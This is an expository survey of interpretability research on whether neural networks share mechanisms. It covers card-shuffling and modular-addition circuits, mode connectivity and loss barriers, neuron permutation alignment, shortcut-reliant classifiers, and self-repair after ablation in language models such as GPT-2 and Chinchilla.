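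They had four kinds of evidence. In one network, two representations explained 85% of the variance in the scores and accounted for nearly all of the input weights. They could recover the matrix for ab from the hidden neurons almost exactly. Removing the part of the activations that carried the main representation's matrix for ab raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing parts that were noise according to the theory did not raise it.

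Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks use cosets, which here are sets such as all the shuffles that move card 1 to position 3. Suppose a neuron checks whether card 1 ends up in position 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to position k, and the second moves the card in position m to position 5, so card 1 ends up there exactly when k = m. The neuron can assign the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions, then add the value of k and subtract the value of m. The total is zero only if the positions match. Checking all 25 combinations of card and final position would determine the combined shuffle.

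In 128 networks, Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of neurons were concentrated on cosets to some degree, usually a very high one. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks.

Both readings could pass these tests because they make many of the same predictions. In the main representation that Chughtai and colleagues found, a shuffle's trace is the number of cards it leaves in place, minus one. The score for c is therefore the number of cards that c and ab put in the same position, minus one. The right answer matches on all five cards and scores 4, while an answer with two cards swapped matches on three and scores 2. A network that only counted matching cards would rank the answers the same way. Ablation does little to distinguish the readings, because largely the same weights are important under both. Recovering the matrices doesn't distinguish them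 either, because a record of where every card goes is enough to work out the matrices.

Stander and colleagues found evidence that favours cosets. If a neuron only has to detect whether a total is zero, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve the neuron, because ReLU discards negative totals. The replacement kept accuracy at 100% and cut the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the representation reading doesn't predict this. They also found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the trivial case where each matrix is 1 or −1. These results make cosets the better-supported account of how the neurons work, although the representations still describe the scores correctly in mathematical terms.

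Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to settle the dispute with proofs, and also proposed their own description, the "ρ-set circuit". If an explanation captures why a network is accurate, researchers should be able to use it to prove a minimum accuracy with less work than checking every input. If it leaves out something important, the guarantee will be weak. A wrong explanation is much less likely to pass this test by chance than a test based on correlation. Passing still doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one, because two different explanations could both lead to good guarantees.

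### The same at which level?

Whether two networks "do the same thing" depends on how much detail the description includes. For the networks that Zhong and colleagues called the Clock and the Pizza, the answer changes from one level to the next:

| Level of description | Do the networks match? |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Yes, both add correctly |
| Overall strategy | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
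| How each circle combines a and b | No, according to Zhong and colleagues; yes, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Which circles and neurons they use | Usually not, even between runs of one design |

The last row reflects what Chughtai and colleagues found when they retrained networks with different random seeds. Every network seemed to use representations, but which ones and how many varied. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for "weak universality", meaning that networks share general principles, and against "strong universality", meaning that networks share specific circuits.

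Even the number of circuits can depend on how we describe them. Stander and colleagues found that neurons for one subgroup were associated with different representations in different runs. We would count these as different circuits if we described them by representation, but as the same circuit if we described them by coset.

The right level of description depends on what the explanation is for. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it averages, because averaging makes nearly opposite pairs fragile, but predicting how many circles a network will need for a larger modulus does not. Networks more easily count as the same when descriptions are more abstract, and at the top of the table all accurate networks do. McCracken and colleagues' strategy is specific enough to be false of some networks, such as one that memorised every sum, but it gives much less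 detail than the Clock or the Pizza about what happens inside.

### Comparing two models without interpreting them

Arguments like these compare two written-out algorithms to determine whether they are the same. Sun and Toneva devised a test that compares the models directly, without first writing out their algorithms. It relies on their principle that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent.

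The test first alters parts of each model that lie outside its circuit for the task. These changes shouldn't affect the interpretation, so each altered model counts as another implementation of the same algorithm. The test then compares a model's internal representations with those of its own variant and those of the other model. Two sets of representations are close if a linear map can translate one into the other with little error. If the two models share an interpretation, a model's own variant should be closer than the other model only about half the time.

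The resulting score, called congruity, runs from 0 to 1. Ten rounds give 20 comparisons, ten for each model. Congruity is 0 if a model's own variant is closer in all 20, 0.6 if it is closer in 14, and 1 if it is closer in 10.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, turned each into a transformer, and generated 100 variants of each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected partial similarity.

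They then applied the test to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier work had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier work, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their representations differ even if they used the same algorithm. The hand-written transformers are therefore a cleaner test. A few pairs from different families had unexpectedly high congruity, which Sun and Toneva could not explain.

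They also proved when similar representations imply similar interpretations. Let D be the distance between two interpretations, defined as the furthest one might have to go from an implementation of either to reach the nearest implementation of the other. Let r be the dissimilarity of the two models' representations. Under some assumptions about how representations relate to circuits and outputs,

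(r − e₁)/(L + 1) ≤ D ≤ r + κ₁ + κ₂ + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are error terms that include how much the models' outputs differ, and L measures how sharply representations can change when a circuit changes slightly. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ from one another. The left side means that very different representations rule out equivalent interpretations, provided L is not too large. The right side means that similar representations show the interpretations to be close only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small. A vague interpretation has many dissimilar implementations, which makes its κ large and the guarantee weak.

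The test therefore still depends on the level of description. It also needs a circuit for each model, so that the researcher knows which parts are safe to alter. For indirect object identification, Sun and Toneva used circuits that others had found. If a model has several working circuits, the choice of circuit determines which variants the test generates and could change the result.

### From many networks to one

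Networks trained on identical data can all reach perfect accuracy and still differ in how they combine their inputs and which representations they use, so a task doesn't determine how a network will solve it. A claim about "the" algorithm for modular addition therefore needs to specify the architecture and training method, and probably also the level of description.

Each network can have a definite algorithm even if networks differ from one another. Zhong and colleagues' two models differed, but each gave clear results on both measurements. A hybrid would also have a definite mechanism, with more than one part. A network's mechanism can also change during training. When Sager and colleagues continued training a network that had already learned the task, using equalised learning signals, its computation spread from about 157 effective neurons to about 254, while its test accuracy stayed near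 100%. One could still identify the neurons it was using at each point.

The dispute over card shuffling is closer to non-identifiability in a single network, because it concerns two explanations of the same kind of network. Training more networks would not have resolved it if each one fitted both explanations. Stander and colleagues made progress by changing the activation function inside trained networks, a test for which the two explanations predicted different results.

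## Low-loss paths between trained networks

Two networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights end up with different final weights. In 2018 two teams independently found that a low-loss path through weight space often connects these solutions, which researchers had pictured as the bottoms of separate valleys with high loss in between. This property is called mode connectivity. Such a path doesn't show that the two networks share a mechanism, even though one can change gradually into the other while performing the task well throughout. Some paths do provide more evidence about mechanisms than others.

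### Finding a path

In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) connected pairs of image classifiers by a path with a single bend. They kept the two trained networks fixed as the ends and trained a third set of weights as the corner. At each step they picked a random point on the path, measured the loss of the network at that point, and moved the corner to reduce it. For one architecture on CIFAR-10, test error was about 7% at the ends and never exceeded 7.3% on the bent path. On the straight line between the ends, it reached 90%, which is no better than guessing.

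Many such paths exist. For one pair of networks 50 apart, two searches put the path's corner at points 29.6 apart. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later connected many networks at once through low-loss regions with several dimensions.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, connected trained networks using a method from chemistry that treats the path between them as an elastic band and lets it settle where the loss is low. For one deep network on CIFAR-10, test error averaged 5.6% at the ends of the paths and 6.0% at their worst points. The networks at the ends differed, since the images that two deep networks misclassified overlapped by at most 70%.

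Predictions also change along a path. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of the network at one end with those of a network 40% of the way along. This reduced errors as much as combining the networks at both ends, so the networks along the path differ by more than relabeling or rescaling.

The same thing happens with modular addition. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) connected pairs of networks trained to add modulo 97, using a search method from *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025). Accuracy stayed above 99.85% along the path, and ten repeats gave similar results. The 2026 paper conjectures that all the low-loss weights form one connected region. If so, that region would contain weights for every algorithm that such a network can learn with low loss, perhaps including the Clock and the Pizza.

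### The loss barrier on a straight line

The loss barrier measures how much worse networks get on the straight line between two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂. If L is the loss, the barrier is

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α from 0 to 1 of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂))]

The first term is the loss of the mixed network, and the second is the average of the two original networks' losses, weighted in the same proportions as the mix. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero.

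Two ReLU units are enough to create a barrier. With input weights (1, −1) and output weights of 1, they compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. Swapping the units gives input weights (−1, 1) and the same function. Here is what happens in between, with the loss as the average squared error on the inputs 1 and −1:

| α | Input weights | Output for x = 1 or −1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
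| ¾ | (½, −½) | ½ | ¼ |
| ½ | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| ¼ | (−½, ½) | ½ | ¼ |
| 0 | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The barrier is 1, although the two networks differ only in the order of their units. Reordering the second network's units to match the first's makes the weights identical and removes the barrier.

Bending the path does not help in a network this small. The first unit's input weight has to pass through zero on its way from 1 to −1. At that point only the other unit responds to x, and only for one sign of x, so the loss is at least ½.

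Adding a third unit solves the problem, as Draxler and colleagues showed with a similar example for XOR. Suppose the spare unit starts with an output weight of 0:

1. Set the spare unit's input weight to −1. This has no effect on the output.
2. Gradually move the second unit's output weight to the spare unit. Both compute ReLU(−x), so the total stays the same.
3. Change the second unit's input weight from −1 to 1, which has no effect because its output weight is now 0.
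4. Move the first unit's output weight to the second unit.
5. Change the first unit's input weight to −1 and give it the spare unit's output weight.

The network computes |x| perfectly at every step, while the handling of negative inputs moves from the second unit to the spare unit and then to the first. A continuous zero-loss path can therefore connect networks that run the same algorithm in different units. In Draxler and colleagues' experiments, loss barriers along curved paths generally shrank as networks became wider and deeper, which fits the idea that spare capacity creates low-loss paths.

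### Reordering the neurons

In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in neuron order explain most loss barriers on straight lines between trained networks. On this view, one can reorder the neurons of most networks found by standard training so that no barrier remains on the line between any two of those networks.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three ways to look for the right ordering. A network with three layers of width 512 has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orderings, too many to try. Their fastest method, weight matching, assumes that two neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights have similar functions. It looks for the ordering that brings the second network's weights as close as possible to the first's. Finding the best ordering for all layers together is computationally intractable in general, so the method improves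 the ordering of one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes and uses no data.

Weight matching removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST and between very wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos, it reduced the barrier by 67%. It also failed to remove the barrier between residual networks of ordinary width and between networks early in training.

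These failures don't refute the conjecture, because the searches may have missed a suitable ordering. Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. They did construct by hand a pair of solutions that no reordering connects. Standard training is unlikely to find such solutions, so the example suggests that linear connectivity depends on how we train networks as well as on their architecture.

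A barrier can also remain after a good match because averaging imperfectly correlated neurons reduces their variance. If two matched neurons each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, their average has a variance of 0.75, and this shrinkage can build up over many layers. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) describes work by Jordan and colleagues, who found that activations can lose variance in this way and proposed rescaling them to correct it.

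A stronger version of the conjecture says that each network needs only one reordering of its neurons to connect it to all the others. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the existing evidence supports only pairwise connections, where the right reordering may depend on which two networks are being connected. If so, there may be no consistent way to label neurons across many networks.

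### Transformers need more than reordering

Transformers also have continuous symmetries, such as rotations of the residual stream, which matching neurons one to one does not account for. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) matched neurons and attention heads and also rotated one model's residual stream to fit the other's. They started from a version of weight matching, then trained the alignment to reduce the loss of networks near the midpoint between the two models. The alignment used only exact symmetries, so both models kept computing their original functions.

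| Alignment | Barrier, image transformer on CIFAR-10 | Barrier, small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Trained, with only reordering in the residual stream | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Trained, with rotations in the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Allowing rotations entirely removed the large barrier that reordering alone had left between the two image transformers. A researcher who stopped after reordering might have concluded that the two models work differently. A barrier is therefore weak evidence of a difference in mechanism until someone has accounted for the architecture's symmetries. The remaining barrier of 0.41 between the language models could reflect a real difference or an imperfect alignment, and we can't determine which from the barrier alone. These language models had only six layers, but in 2026 Tran and colleagues extended the tests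 to 12-layer models, including some with rotary position encoding.

### Classifiers that rely on different cues

Most of this work compares networks trained in the same way, which may well have learned similar things. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained networks to differ. They added a 3 × 3 box to CIFAR-10 images in a position that depended on the image's label, so a classifier could predict the label from the box alone. Networks trained with the box learned to rely on it because it was the easier cue, while networks trained without it had to use the object.

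Lubana and colleagues define two models as mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of interventions on the input. A model is invariant to an intervention if the intervention doesn't increase its loss on average. They tested each network on images with the box, without it, with the box in a random position, and with the box in place but the object replaced. Moving the box lowered performance only in the networks that relied on it.

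This definition of "mechanism" is much looser than one that specifies an algorithm and where it runs. A Clock and a Pizza that both add every pair correctly would count as similar, because no change to the inputs affects only one of them. The definition also depends on the list of interventions. Two classifiers that ignore the box might still differ in whether they use an object's shape or its texture, and these four tests would not detect that difference.

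Lubana and colleagues easily found curved low-loss paths between networks that used the box and networks that did not. They also derived from earlier theorems that such paths must exist if the networks have enough parameters. So a curved low-loss path between two networks is not evidence that they use the same cue, let alone the same algorithm. Straight paths between the networks had loss barriers, even after Lubana and colleagues reordered the neurons.

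Lubana and colleagues conjectured that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path connects them after allowing for symmetries. This implies that networks invariant to the same things should always be linearly connected after a suitable alignment. Ainsworth and colleagues' narrower networks seem to conflict with this, because they were trained on the same data and probably relied on similar cues, but reordering their units did not remove the loss barriers between them. If they did rely on similar cues, either a better alignment exists or the conjecture is false for narrow networks. Lubana and colleagues also thought that symmetries other than reordering were unlikely to matter much, but later results contradict this for transformers.

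Even if the conjecture is true, a straight path without a barrier doesn't show that the models at its ends are similar. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, and a linear model gives the simplest one. Suppose the object is coded as x₁, the box as x₂, and the two are always equal in training. The first model outputs x₁ and the second outputs x₂. Every model on the straight path between them outputs αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, which is the right answer whenever x₁ = x₂, so the barrier is zero. But on an image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

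Very wide networks may be a practical case of such exceptions, which Lubana and colleagues regard as mainly theoretical. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes recent work in which increasingly wide models tended to be linearly connected without any alignment. The proposed explanation is that the two sets of weights interfere so little that the merged model increasingly behaves like an ensemble, which combines the predictions of separate models. If so, a merged network could have low loss because it contains both mechanisms side by side.

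### Fine-tuning across a barrier

Lubana and colleagues also tried to correct a network that relied on the box by training it further on clean images. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two, and the fine-tuned network responded differently to changes in the box.

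This suggested connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), a method that deliberately pushes the network across a barrier. Its training loss has three parts. The first rewards correct answers on clean images. The second uses images with the box and pushes the loss along the straight line back to the original network towards 1. The third brings the network's average internal representation of each class on images with the box closer to its average on images without the box.

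The table shows accuracy for a network originally trained with the box in 60% of its images and then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean ones:

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | CBFT |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in the usual position, object swapped | 83.4% | 8.8% |

Both networks do about equally well on clean images, so testing only on those would not reveal how they differ. When the object no longer matches the box, the ordinarily fine-tuned network's predictions mostly match the box, while the CBFT network's predictions match it no more often than chance.

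The method worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When 90% of the original images had a cue, the CBFT network scored 28.5% without the cue and 72.9% with it, so it still relied heavily on the cue.

CBFT's success supports the link between barriers and mechanisms only indirectly, because the third part of the loss directly trains the network to ignore the box. In principle, a network could satisfy the barrier part just by reordering its neurons, as the |x| example shows. Lubana and colleagues found that both parts were important. The barrier part helps move the network to a different solution, and the third part helps select one that ignores the box.

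### Text classifiers that generalise differently

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found differences that nobody had deliberately introduced between copies of BERT, a pretrained language model. The copies came from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) and were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their training differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final layer.

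The models scored similarly on ordinary test sentences but very differently on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The dog was scared by the cat" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a model that mostly checks for shared words may predict that it does.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best on HANS with the five that did worst. Models within each group were well connected by straight lines, while the lines between the groups tended to have barriers. The barriers appeared on ordinary test sentences, so one could find the groups without HANS. Grouping all the models by the barriers between them predicted their HANS accuracy much better than did the sharpness of each model's minimum, an older proposed indicator of how well a model generalises. The researchers also found similar groups among models trained to recognise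 paraphrased questions.

They also tried to remove the barriers by matching neurons across models with Ainsworth and colleagues' methods, but the best match they found left the neurons in their original order. This is plausible, since all the models started from the same pretrained weights. Symmetry is therefore a less likely explanation for the barriers than it would be for networks trained from scratch, though a better alignment could still exist.

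The groups also differed somewhat in how well they performed on ordinary test sentences, so the barriers may partly reflect that difference. Models also varied within each group. Mixing two models that relied on shortcuts often gave a network with a lower loss on HANS than either, so the low-loss region around the shortcut models also contained better models that training had not found.

Someone choosing between two models with equal test scores can check for a loss barrier between them. The check takes little compute, and a barrier suggests that the models may behave differently on unusual inputs. Finding out how they differ still requires testing them on such inputs, and finding out why requires looking inside the models. Two models that rely on the same shortcut could detect shared words with different attention heads, and their HANS scores would not distinguish them.

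## Ablating language models and watching them compensate

Comparing two models can show that they rely on different cues, but not which parts of each model produce its behaviour. To find out, researchers usually ablate a part and measure how much worse the model performs. Language models often perform only slightly worse, even when the part plainly contributes to the output, because the rest of the network compensates. Sometimes this compensation reveals a second mechanism for the same behaviour, and sometimes it has a more mundane explanation.

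### The circuit that kept working

Researchers first saw this in GPT-2 small, with Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. The circuit's 26 attention heads fall into seven classes. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", duplicate token heads and induction heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. The induction heads rely on previous token heads. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last word, where it makes three name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Two negative name mover heads instead lower the logit of any name they attend to.

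Wang and colleagues found the seventh class when they ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. The logit difference, which is Mary's logit minus John's, fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the name to the output. The researchers picked the eight with the largest influence and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, only four had closely resembled name movers. Two others had copied both names equally, and the last two had favoured "John".

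Faithfulness alone doesn't justify including the backup heads in the circuit. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model and checks whether the two still agree. The smaller circuit fails when the name movers are removed because it has no other heads to copy the name, while the full model can still do so. The 26-head circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But a search for the most damaging sets found some that made the circuit and model differ by up to 3.09, so the 26-head circuit was also incomplete.

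### Direct and total effects

There are two natural ways to measure what a component contributes. Let Y be the logit of the answer, z the component's normal output and z′ its ablated output. Let m stand for the normal outputs of all the other components, and m′ for their outputs after they have responded to the ablation. With the signs chosen so that a helpful component has a positive effect,

direct effect = Y(z, m) − Y(z′, m)

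total effect = Y(z, m) − Y(z′, m′)

A component's direct effect is its effect on the answer's logit when the rest of the network is held fixed, while its total effect includes how the rest of the network responds. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, researchers can calculate a direct effect without ablating anything. They multiply the component's output by the weights that turn the residual stream into the answer's logit, keeping the final normalisation as it was. To measure a total effect, they have to ablate the component and run the network again.

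*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect in most layers of a language model. One would expect the total effect to be larger, since ablating a component also deprives later components of its output. The direct effect minus the total effect measures how much the network compensated.

The two numbers together still don't determine what happened. McGrath and colleagues give a toy model with one component and one later part that responds to it. Here it is with the component's normal output set to 3:

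| | Component | Later part | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, component ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup, component ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In both networks the component has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 0. In the erasure network, the later part always cancels the component, so the component never influences the output. In the backup network, the component supplies the whole output and has a perfect substitute. The two networks can be told apart by reading the later part's activation in an intact run.

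### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn by substituting values from other prompts, and recorded how the direct effects of all later layers changed.

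"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Many later MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the model's top prediction, and after the ablation they lowered it less. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

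Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. That figure measures predictability, not how much of the loss the network recovered. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers erasing less, rather than from other attention heads taking over. Attention played a larger role after ablations in earlier layers. A single figure for compensation therefore mixes the toy model's two cases, and only the attention response looks like a backup.

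Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that can manage without them. But in this experiment the Chinchilla model repaired itself even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training might occasionally break components by itself, which would have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

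### One head at a time

Ablating a whole layer is drastic, and smaller ablations might have given cleaner results. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary training text. They used 1 million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer for the others. For each head, they looked mainly at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest.

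The network partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers. On average, ablating one of these heads lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect. The amount of self-repair varied a lot between tokens. On some there was hardly any, and on others the network overcompensated, so that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

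Some of the repair didn't come from attention heads or MLP layers at all. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer with no other components after it, the change in the logit is

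Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's direct effect.

It would be odd to call this rescaling a second mechanism for the behaviour. If the ablated head's direct effect drops to zero, the formula simplifies to

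new logit = (S/S′) · (logit − direct effect)

Rescaling multiplies what the other components contribute to the logit, so if the head had contributed all of it, there would be nothing left to multiply. It also multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, so it can make the model more confident but cannot change which token has the highest logit.

It is uncertain how much repair comes from rescaling. Rushing and Nanda put it at roughly 30%, but they describe this figure in one place as a share of self-repair and in another as a share of the head's direct effect, and they advise against treating it as precise. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) audited compensation on a task of judging statements true or false, and could attribute at most 4.5% of it to rescaling. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) kept the normalisation fixed while ablating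 the name movers in GPT-2 small, and about 80% of the rise in the backup heads' importance remained. These experiments measured different things, but the IOI backups are clearly not a side effect of normalisation.

### Removing something to suppress

Part of the compensation on IOI comes from the negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of these heads, head 7 in layer 10, does on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. When the researchers deleted everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

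In the IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads suppress "Mary". Ablating the name movers leaves much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair on this task. The backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it. When the name movers are gone, the backup heads attend to the name more and raise its logit.

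Rushing and Nanda found MLP neurons that behave like the negative heads. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. In one 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least a tenth of a particular head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved vary with the text. For a head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairing neurons on more than 16% of tokens.

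This kind of repair is not evidence of an alternative circuit. In a network with one copying head and one suppressing head, the copying head's total effect is smaller than its direct effect, even though the network has only one way to produce the answer. The network would have another way to do the task only if other components supplied the answer themselves.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the different kinds of compensation with an exact formula:

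H = D − R − B − N

When the ten strongest name-retrieving heads of GPT-2 XL were ablated, the logit difference fell by 0.97 logits less than the direct contribution those heads lost, because the rest of the network compensated. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 of this compensation, and the net change in all other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51. The remainder, about 0.14, came from normalisation.

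Compensation was weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after removing heads that together directly contributed 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model ended 0.05 logits above its normal score, while the 12-billion-parameter model ended about 0.38 below. One reason is that the smaller model had more suppression to release, about 25% of its normal logit difference compared with 5% in the larger model.

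The larger model still had backups. In a similar experiment, its other attention heads added a net of only 0.07 logits after the damage. But when Gupta and colleagues held the heads that responded most at their normal outputs, the loss grew by about 0.30 logits. Opposing responses may have cancelled out in the net figure, although the researchers have not confirmed this. A small net response is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backups.

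### Gradual responses

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has one explanation after all, and that nothing switches on when a component fails. Instead of deleting a neuron's output, they varied its signal gradually. They measured this signal by a dose, λ, which is 1 at the neuron's normal value, −1 at its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. They then measured how much a later part of the network, E, contributed to the right verdict at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

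E(λ) = own + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later parts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so the part contributed more as the neuron's signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues call such parts counterweights and describe self-repair as the release of existing opposition.

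The straight lines are good evidence against a backup that stays idle until the signal has nearly gone and then suddenly takes over. They do not show that every negative slope is a released opposition. A part with E = −λ opposes the answer in normal operation and stops when the signal disappears. A part with E = 1 − λ acts as a backup, contributing nothing in normal operation and 1 when the signal disappears. Both have a slope of −1, so distinguishing them requires measuring the part's contribution in normal operation, at λ = 1. Gong and colleagues found that the IOI backup heads together contribute +0.57 to the logit difference normally and +1.68 after the name movers are ablated, so as a group they help with the task in both conditions.

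### Cancellation without any damage

Layers can also counteract one another without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and layers further apart did not show it.

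The models learn this correction during pretraining. In OLMo 7B there was no consistent pattern after 5% of training, but it had begun to appear by 21%. The correction also depends causally on the earlier layer. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they shrank it, the opposition weakened. The next layer cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others. The researchers suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, but they have not tested this idea directly.

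GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show adjacent-layer correction. Patrawala and colleagues note that both use dropout, which may be why. Adjacent-layer correction therefore cannot explain the IOI backups, which are in GPT-2 small. In the five families that do show it, what a layer writes does not reliably indicate what reaches the output, because the next layer may remove some of it. A later layer that opposes an earlier one less after an ablation may also be performing its usual computation on a smaller input.

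### Dividing the credit

Suppose that component A adds 3 to the right answer's logit, and component B adds 2 only if someone cuts A. The logit is 3 when both are present, 3 with only A, 2 with only B and 0 with neither. Several reasonable measures of importance give different results:

| Question | Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it add in a normal run? | Direct effect | 3 | 0 |
| What is lost if we cut it alone? | Total effect | 1 | 0 |
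| What is lost if we cut it after the other one has gone? | Conditional effect | 3 | 2 |
| What is its average share? | Shapley value | 2 | 1 |

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. In a network, a component's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the logit when components are added to an empty network one at a time, in every possible order. A adds 3 if it comes first and 3 − 2 = 1 if it comes second, for an average of 2. B adds 2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 1. These shares add up to 3, the full logit, whereas the total effects add up to 1. Neuron Shapley applies this idea to individual neurons.

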